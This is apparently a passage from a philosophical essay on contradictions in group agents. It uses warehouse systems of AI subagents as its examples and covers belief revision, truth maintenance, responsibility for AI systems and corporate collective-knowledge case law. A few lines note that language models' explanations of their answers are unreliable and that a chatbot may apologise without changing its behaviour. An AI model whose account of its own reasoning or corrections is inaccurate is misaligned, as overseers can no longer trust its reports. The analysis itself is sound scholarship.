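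The payment warehouse divides the accounts further, and here it matters how dispatch reads the store. If dispatch always has both rules in its context and obeys the one at the top, it overlooks an obvious conflict in active memory with every order, which Cherniak's theory treats as a serious failure. The models that Poikarayil and colleagues tested did something similar when they repeated an outdated fact even though its replacement was also in context, although, unlike dispatch, they had a rule for choosing between the two. Fragmentation is little help here, because dispatch has the same information whichever way it decides.

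Now suppose dispatch stops reading at the first rule it finds. A two-row table covers every order. Dispatch ships if it reads the rule about same-day shipping and waits if it reads the rule about payment. Each row is consistent and corresponds to a real difference in what dispatch read. A fragmentation theorist could therefore say that this warehouse has beliefs about when to ship, at least from one order to the next. Cherniak would find this less convincing, since dispatch in effect recalls its rules at random. For an interpretationist, attributing these beliefs adds very little if somebody has to look up the search results for each order.

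The payment warehouse still has beliefs. When it ships an order, it sends the right goods to the right address, and it buys more stock when the shelves are low. Its beliefs about goods, addresses and stock explain these actions, and only the timing is unpredictable. A system would lose its beliefs altogether only if contradictions made nearly everything it did this irregular. A single contradictory rule rarely does that, even if it affects every shipment.

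The warehouses can rank differently on Pettit's test. Suppose a customer complains to the payment warehouse that one order shipped at once and an identical one waited two days. The subagents find the two conflicting rules, keep the one about payment, delete the other, and follow the remaining rule from then on. Someone also tells the door warehouse that its two entries about the door contradict each other. It thanks them and apologises but leaves both entries in place, as it has done with every contradiction reported to it. On Pettit's view, the payment warehouse has the better claim to be an agent that can reason, even though nobody could have predicted when it would ship an order before the customer complained.

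## Who must repair a collective's contradictions

When a customer complained, the payment warehouse's subagents found the two conflicting rules and deleted one. The company that runs the warehouse could have had an engineer delete it instead, and the customer wouldn't have noticed the difference. Whether it matters who repairs a contradiction depends on why the contradiction needs to be repaired.

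### Three meanings of "must"

In one sense, a collective must repair some of its contradictions because it wouldn't be an agent otherwise. Someone who moves chess pieces at random isn't playing chess, even badly. Likewise, if a system let contradictions spread until they disrupted nearly everything it did, it would have no beliefs left to criticise. Cherniak's conditions are requirements of this kind.

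We might also mean that the collective would be irrational not to make the repair. Only an agent can be irrational, and even an agent may have more important things to do. The door warehouse, for example, has little reason to find out whether its door is green.

Finally, a person or organisation may have a moral or legal duty to make the repair, usually for somebody else's sake. Suppose two signs on a footpath point to the same village in opposite directions. The signs can't be irrational, because they have no beliefs, but whoever looks after them ought to correct one so that walkers don't get lost.

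The pump warehouse tells customers that their pumps will be late and then ships them on time. It would still have beliefs if this went on for years, so it can be an agent without fixing the problem. But leaving it alone is irrational, because the messages annoy customers and would be easy to correct. The warehouse's owner also owes those customers accurate information.

Even if a collective needs repairs to be an agent, that doesn't determine who should make them. A charge of irrationality applies to the collective itself, but the duty to make repairs can fall on someone outside it, such as the company that wrote its software.

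### Members, reviewers and engineers

If every member is responsible for repair, the members can together remove more than they need to. The three voters described earlier accept p, q and r by two votes to one and unanimously reject "p and q and r". If each tries to fix this by changing one vote without telling the others, A might stop supporting p, B might stop supporting r, and C might stop supporting q. The group would then reject all three claims, although rejecting one would have been enough. In the warehouse, the subagents that wrote entries 1 and 2 might both notice the conflict and delete their own entries, leaving no record of whether the pump is in stock.

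An authorised unit can prevent this. An appeal court can overrule a lower court, and a coordinating subagent can decide which entry the others should use. But neither can resolve a conflict that never reaches it. Courts generally wait for somebody to bring a case, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the lead agent often did not receive both conflicting figures.

The members could also decide together which judgment to reverse, as in Pettit's straw-vote procedure. This suits commitments that bind everyone, such as the journal's promise to freeze its price, but it would be a slow way to settle simple factual questions, such as whether there is a pump on a shelf.

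Sometimes only an outsider can remove the cause of a group's contradictions. Szigeti (2014), in *Why Change the Subject?*, considers a tenure committee whose university requires it to vote separately on a candidate's research, teaching and service and then on tenure. Under these rules, the committee may contradict itself however careful its members are, and only whoever wrote the rules can change them. Similarly, if two subagents keep disagreeing because one has the wrong date, correcting their entries one by one won't prevent new disagreements.

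Dividing the work of repair therefore makes sense. Members can report conflicts they notice, a unit with access to the relevant records can settle them, and the designer can change whatever keeps producing them. In a small committee, the same people might do all three.

### How a group could make itself an agent

Pettit says that group agents are "made, not born". In *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Townsend (2013) asks who makes them. If a group becomes an agent by reasoning about its own judgments, it apparently has to be able to reason first, which would already make it an agent.

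People whose combined judgments are inconsistent don't always need to repair them. Townsend imagines a television station asking three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace either *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. Two of the three want diving to replace one of the shows, but two want to keep *Game of Thrones* and two want to keep *Mad Men*. This is awkward for the station, but the viewers have nothing to repair, because they aren't trying to do anything together. If they pooled their money and bought the station, they would have to deal with the inconsistency themselves.

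Pettit can explain the difference by assuming only that the viewers have a joint intention, not that they have become an agent. Each viewer intends that they run the station together and intends to do their own part, because they believe the others have similar intentions, and all of them are aware of this. Contradictory decisions would frustrate something each of them wants. Townsend accepts that a set of people can need consistency for this reason before they form an agent.

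Pettit says a group's members can act jointly to set up procedures that keep their shared judgments rational. Townsend objects that a member who submits to such a procedure is acting as part of the group's machinery, no longer as an individual agent, and that nobody can intend this beforehand. He compares it to wanting to discover by accident that one's partner is having an affair. One can hope for this, but a discovery one tried to bring about would not be an accident.

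The comparison isn't convincing because following a group's procedure, unlike making an accidental discovery, is something people can do on purpose. A new judge can intend to apply precedents from cases they would have decided differently, and still be acting when they apply them. Committee members can likewise agree in advance to change a vote when the committee's record requires it.

Szigeti uses a regress argument against the view that groups choose their own procedures as collective reasoners. Choosing a procedure is itself a decision, so if a group needs a rational procedure to make rational decisions, it seems to need an earlier procedure for choosing that one, and so on without end. But a group doesn't have to choose its first procedure collectively. A founder can propose one, a law can impose one, or people can fall into a habit of voting and improve on it later. For a system of subagents,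 the designer usually supplies the first procedure.

Townsend tentatively suggests that other people's attitudes also help to make a group an agent. He draws on Robert Brandom's reading of Hegel, in which a person's standing as a rational agent depends partly on whether a community recognizes them as one. The journal committee fits this suggestion, since subscribers took the January price freeze as the journal's promise, and their complaints would give the committee a reason to start checking its decisions against one another. However, recognition can't be enough, because a notepad couldn't keep promises even if people complained to it.

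### Do groups repair themselves?

Szigeti accepts that a group can be irrational when all its members are rational, but denies that groups reason. On his view, only individuals restore a group's consistency. When B votes against q so that the committee has a position it can act on, B's reason concerns the group, but it is still B's reason. Szigeti argues that any reason for the group must be a reason for at least one individual, because reasons guide actions and only individuals act.

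Pettit agrees that "whatever a group agent does is done by individual agents". The argument shows that a group's reasons have to reach somebody who can act on them, but they might still be the group's reasons. A treasurer has a reason to pay a company's electricity bill because the company owes the money. Similarly, B has a reason to change a vote because the committee has contradicted itself. We can't explain B's reason without mentioning the committee's contradiction, though Szigeti is right that we needn't imagine a further mind that notices it.

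The disagreement matters more when nobody repairs the contradiction. Suppose the tenure committee discovers that its judgments conflict, but no member will change a vote, and a candidate suffers as a result. Szigeti would blame the members, either equally or according to how good their reasons for refusing were. He worries that if we blamed the committee instead, people could escape responsibility by forming groups. Pettit worries that if we never blame groups, people can organise themselves so that nobody is fully responsible for what they do together. We can avoid both problems by allowing that the committee and its members can both be responsible.

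Szigeti's argument is harder to apply to software. If subagents aren't agents with reasons of their own, no individual inside the warehouse system can have the reasons that restore its consistency. We would then have to attribute them to the whole system or to the people who built it.

### When every repair comes from outside

Suppose an engineer visits a warehouse every night and removes any contradictions from its records, and the subagents never remove any themselves. During the day the records are nearly consistent, and we can predict most of what the system does from them, so an interpretationist should conclude that the system has beliefs. Taken literally, Cherniak's condition implies that it doesn't, because the agent itself must be disposed to eliminate some of its inconsistencies.

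The literal reading is probably too strict. People rely on accountants, editors and spouses to catch their contradictions, and nobody thinks they lose their beliefs by doing so. Pettit's cylinder robot also owes its consistency to other people. He holds that the rationality of simple agents is "secured by their make-up or design" (quoted in Townsend). If a designer's work before the robot is switched on counts towards its rationality, it would be strange to exclude repairs the designer makes later.

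How the system responds to a correction matters more than who makes it. Suppose the engineer deletes entry 1, which listed the pump as in stock. In one warehouse, dispatch then cancels the courier, and the subagent that buys stock orders a pump. In another, nothing happens until the engineer also cancels the courier and orders the pump. The first system's records guide its actions, even though it needs help to keep them in order. The second system does little more than store records, and the engineer's beliefs explain what happens there.

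We could also count the engineer as part of the collective. If the engineer works for the company, the company, made up of people and software, repairs its own contradictions and may meet Pettit's standard for an agent that reasons. The software alone doesn't meet that standard, because it never recognises a contradiction as a mistake. We can still predict this afternoon's shipments from the software's beliefs alone, but we need to include the engineer to predict how the warehouse will handle a new kind of conflict next month.

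A system can therefore have beliefs even if all its repairs come from outside, though perhaps only while the repairs continue. If its records would become chaotic during the engineer's two-week holiday, we shouldn't expect to predict much from them by the end of it.

### The smallest repair may be the wrong one

Whoever makes the repair has to decide what to give up. In the original warehouse store, entries 1 and 2 disagree about whether the pump is in stock, entry 3 says that order 12 ships today if it is, and entry 4 says that the order won't ship. Deleting entry 1 removes both contradictions, and every other solution requires deleting at least two entries. But entry 1 may be the best supported of the four, as in two of these cases:

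| What supports the entries | What to give up | What the store then implies |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 comes from an old delivery note, and somebody has just searched the shelves. | Entry 1 | The pump is missing and the order won't ship. |
| A subagent has just photographed the pump. Entry 4 comes from yesterday's schedule. | Entries 2 and 4 | The pump is in stock and the order ships. |
| A subagent has just photographed the pump, but the courier has cancelled. | Entries 2 and 3 | The pump is in stock but the order won't ship. |

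The best-known theory of how to make such choices is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It covers three kinds of change to an agent's beliefs. In expansion, the agent adds a claim. In contraction, it gives one up, which often means giving up others too. For example, a system that accepts entries 1 and 3 can't give up "order 12 ships today" without also dropping one of those entries, because together they entail that claim. In revision, the agent accepts a new claim and stays consistent, which it can do by giving up the claim's denial before adding the claim.

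Under AGM, revision must produce consistent beliefs unless the new claim contradicts itself, and it should discard no more than necessary. Several revisions may meet these conditions, so theorists add a ranking, called entrenchment, of how reluctant the agent is to give up each claim. In the last case in the table, the photograph makes entry 1 more entrenched than entry 2, and the courier's message makes entry 4 more entrenched than the general rule in entry 3.

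The theory doesn't specify where the ranking comes from. It also assumes that the agent always accepts the new claim, so a system that revised its beliefs with every incoming message would have the same fault as a store that keeps whatever was written last. Later theories let an agent reject new information. AGM also describes beliefs that are closed under inference, so a single contradiction would commit the agent to every claim, with nothing to distinguish the ones worth keeping. Sven Ove Hansson and others have adapted the theory to plain lists of claims, where a repair removes at least one claim from each minimally inconsistent set. This version suits a shared store much better.

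### Keeping a record of reasons

A truth maintenance system keeps the information needed for a good ranking. The computer scientist Jon Doyle described one in 1979, a program that records each claim with the reasons for it and accepts a claim only while at least one of those reasons still holds.

Suppose a store records that entry 1 depends on a delivery note, that "order 12 ships today" depends on entries 1 and 3, and that a courier booking depends on the claim that the order ships. If the note turns out to describe a different pump, the program withdraws entry 1, then the claim about the order, and then the reason for the booking. It keeps the forklift's inspection date. If a camera had also recorded the pump, entry 1 would have a second reason and stay. The program keeps withdrawn claims on file so it can restore them if their reasons turn out to be good.

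When the program finds a contradiction, it can trace the reasons back to the assumptions behind it. In 1986, Johan de Kleer described a version that labels each claim with the sets of assumptions it depends on and records which assumptions can't hold together. This version can work out what would follow if the delivery note were right and what would follow if the shelf count were right, and keep the two sets of conclusions separate until somebody checks.

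Finding the assumptions behind a contradiction doesn't show which of them is false. But once the false one is known, a record of what depended on it makes the rest much easier to correct. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, assistants often accepted a correction while their work still showed traces of the old assumption. They could use such a record to find what still needed correcting.

The record helps only if it contains the real reasons. A proof checker can confirm that one mathematical statement follows from others. A language model's account of why it wrote an entry is less reliable, because models' explanations hardly change when they reverse their answers. Logging what each subagent had in its context and which tools it used would be safer, though the log would show only what the subagent could have relied on.

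People don't keep complete records of this kind either. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1986 that we routinely forget why we came to believe things, and that remembering every reason would clutter our minds. A company can store its reasons cheaply, so it has less excuse for not keeping them.

### Following the evidence

Hedden thinks that a group that believes what its evidence supports, as he recommends, will be consistent without aiming at consistency. He takes the idea from Niko Kolodny's 2007 work on individuals. Suppose you should believe a claim only if your evidence supports it, and evidence can't support both a claim and its denial. If you believe both, at least one belief lacks support, and you would be wrong to hold that belief even if you had no others. Kolodny concludes that there is no separate requirement to be consistent. Hedden needs only the weaker claim that people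 who follow their evidence will be consistent as a by-product.

In a 2015 paper that Hedden discusses, Lara Buchak and Pettit argue that this can't work for groups. They regard members' judgments as the group's "evidence-channels", much as the senses are a person's, so a majority for p gives the group evidence for p. In the discursive dilemma, majorities support claims that can't all be true, so a group that followed its evidence perfectly would contradict itself.

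Hedden replies that majorities often accept falsehoods, and on his view falsehoods can't be evidence. A group can still take account of what its members think, since it is a fact, and so possible evidence, that two of three members accept p. That fact may make p more likely without establishing it. A few claims that contradict one another can't all be highly probable, so facts about the votes can't strongly support them all.

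In a better argument, Buchak and Pettit argue that a person who finds that they believe contradictory things learns that they have misjudged some of their evidence. A group may not learn this, because its members may have seen different evidence and each judged it correctly. One subagent read a delivery note and another looked at an empty shelf. Neither made a mistake, so asking each to check its own reasoning wouldn't help.

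A group can learn more by combining its members' evidence than by combining their opinions. Suppose somebody draws an object from an urn that contains equal numbers of black cubes, white cubes, black balls and white balls. One member learns that the object is black, and another learns that it is a cube. Each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is a black cube, and averaging their opinions gives the same figure. Their combined evidence makes it certain that it is. Hedden uses this example to show that a group shouldn't always adopt even its members' unanimous view.

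Hedden doesn't settle what counts as a group's evidence. It might be everything any member has learned, only what most members have learned, or only what all of them have. The group in the urn example can be certain on the first view, but on the last it has learned neither fact. Hedden leans towards a fourth view, that a group's evidence depends partly on how the group is organised. This seems right for the warehouse. If a subagent sees an empty shelf and shuts down before telling anyone, its observation doesn't guide the system.

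His approach has two other limits. First, it assumes that evidence supports only one attitude to each claim. If trusting and distrusting delivery notes were both reasonable policies, one subagent could accept entry 1 and another entry 2 without either going against the evidence. The system would then need a separate reason to choose a single policy. Second, if support means high probability, a group can follow its evidence and still hold a contradiction as subtle as the historian's.

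Hedden also separates what a group ought to believe from the procedure it should use to form its beliefs. He thinks only practical experience can show which procedures work well, and notes that researchers have studied this much more for preferences than for beliefs. He can therefore be right about what a repaired store should contain even if Buchak and Pettit are right that a group can't learn from a contradiction alone how to repair it. In the warehouse, somebody has to compare the note with the shelf, and perhaps go and look again.

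### Responsibility in companies and AI systems

Contradictions in a warehouse's records can harm people who have no say in how it is run. Suppose one entry marks a pump as recalled for a dangerous fault, another marks it as safe, and dispatch ships it. List's account of responsibility covers such harms in both companies and AI systems.

List begins with responsibility gaps, where individuals' responsibility adds up to less than we would assign to one person who had done the same thing. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List thinks we can sometimes close such gaps by holding the company itself responsible.

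List proposes three conditions that an entity must meet to be responsible for harm it causes. It must be able to judge right and wrong and respond to those judgments, have or have reasonable access to the information it needs to assess its choices, and control what it does. A company may meet these conditions through its ethics committees and compliance departments. An AI system could in principle meet them too, but it would need more than the beliefs and goals that make something an agent. It can be hard to tell whether a system responds to its own judgments, as when a chatbot apologises without changing anything.

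The condition about information affects who must repair a contradiction. If both entries about the recalled pump are in a store that dispatch can search, the system has reasonable access to the conflict, even if no subagent has read both. This is harder to claim if the entries are in two databases that no subagent can open together. In that case, the people who separated the databases may bear more responsibility.

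According to List, people share responsibility for what a group or an AI system does if they knowingly and willingly carried out the action, authorised it as an owner, director or regulator, or designed the organisation or software. So the duty to repair the recall records might fall on the manager who operates the system, the company that owns it and the firm that programmed it. But causing a system to exist doesn't make someone responsible for everything it does, just as parents aren't normally responsible for what their adult children do.

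These human responsibilities may still leave some harms for which nobody is responsible. List therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives take on full responsibility. If a system isn't fit, he suggests that strict liability may be appropriate, which means its owner or operator pays for any harm even if nobody was at fault. In the warehouse example, strict liability would give the company a strong reason to look for contradictions, and a court wouldn't have to decide whether the subagents have beliefs.

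### Adding up what employees know

Courts have had to decide whether a company knows something when each of its employees knows only part of it. The leading American case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report any cash withdrawal of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than that by handing one teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank didn't report the withdrawals until after a grand jury subpoenaed it.

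The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", as long as they had learned it through their work. Under this instruction, if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it just for poor internal communication. The First Circuit upheld the instruction, reasoning that large corporations divide up their knowledge and shouldn't be able to plead innocence just because no single employee had all of it.

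However, the prosecution also had to prove that the bank had broken the law wilfully. The jury could find this only if an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its obligations. There was evidence of both. A teller testified that a head teller had known the withdrawals were reportable and had once chosen not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer". The case therefore doesn't show that a company can be guilty of a wilful crime just because its employees' innocent pieces of knowledge add up. (McDonough and two head tellers were also on trial, but only the bank was convicted.)

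NYU's *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* points out that adding up what people know isn't enough to produce new knowledge. Suppose one employee knows that a customer withdrew $5,500, another knows that the same customer withdrew another $5,500, and a third knows the reporting rule. Someone must still add the amounts and conclude that the bank has to file a report. Courts that use the collective knowledge doctrine attribute such conclusions to the company too, in effect holding it to a partial closure of its employees' knowledge that none of them has carried out. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis argues that this debate has overlooked the difference between having information and having knowledge.

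The doctrine also works differently for knowledge and belief. Only truths can be known, so the sum of what employees know is always consistent, but the sum of what they believe may not be. If a court added up everything the warehouse's subagents had written, it would find that the company believed the pump was both in stock and not in stock. To add up what the subagents knew, the court would first have to find out which entries were true.

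Later courts have disagreed. *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (D.C. Circuit, 2010) concerned a company that had advised the US nuclear regulator on rules for recycling radioactive materials while also working for firms with an interest in those rules. Its contract required it to avoid and disclose such conflicts. The trial judge told the jury to combine what all the employees knew into "one collective pool of information", and the jury found that the company had knowingly made false claims for payment. The judgment totaled about $6.5 million.

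The D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial on the false claims. The False Claims Act covers companies that know their claims are false, deliberately avoid finding out or recklessly disregard the truth, but it doesn't punish honest mistakes. The jury instruction could have made the company liable because two employees who had each behaved reasonably had never spoken to each other. The court distinguished the Bank of New England case, where proof of intent had depended on particular employees. It added that the Act already dealt with companies whose structure kept them from learning the truth, if they had been at least reckless. It upheld the jury's separate $78 award for breach of contract.

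Other decisions differ on whether a company can be held responsible for its employees' combined knowledge. Proskauer's *Corporate Scienter Requires Link Between Employees with Knowledge and the Alleged Misstatements* describes *Jackson v. Abernathy*, a Second Circuit case about companies that made surgical gowns. The court held that investors couldn't prove fraud by showing that some employees knew of misconduct, unless those employees were connected to the companies' misleading public statements. But prosecutors used collective knowledge to convict the utility PG&E of wilful safety violations after one of its gas pipelines exploded in California in 2010, killing eight people. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2016), they did so without establishing that any particular employee had a guilty mind. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) reports that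 some courts have endorsed adding up employees' knowledge, but many have not, especially in civil cases.

Critics worry most about cases where nobody was careless. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* describes how the broadest version of the doctrine could make a company guilty of filing a false return even if the only employee who knew it was false was off sick that day. In 1997, Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein called this version "a frightening bedtime story". They read the Bank of New England case as requiring the company to have been wilfully blind.

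The D.C. Circuit's standard seems fairer than adding up what employees knew, because it depends on how the company handled that knowledge. These cases were about human employees, but a similar standard could apply to the company that runs the warehouse. Suppose it stored recall notices where dispatch couldn't read them and ignored repeated warnings about this. If dispatch then shipped a recalled pump, a court could reasonably treat the company as reckless, even though no subagent had seen both records. If the company instead checked its records every hour and the pump left ten minutes after the recall notice arrived, the shipment would look more like an honest mistake.
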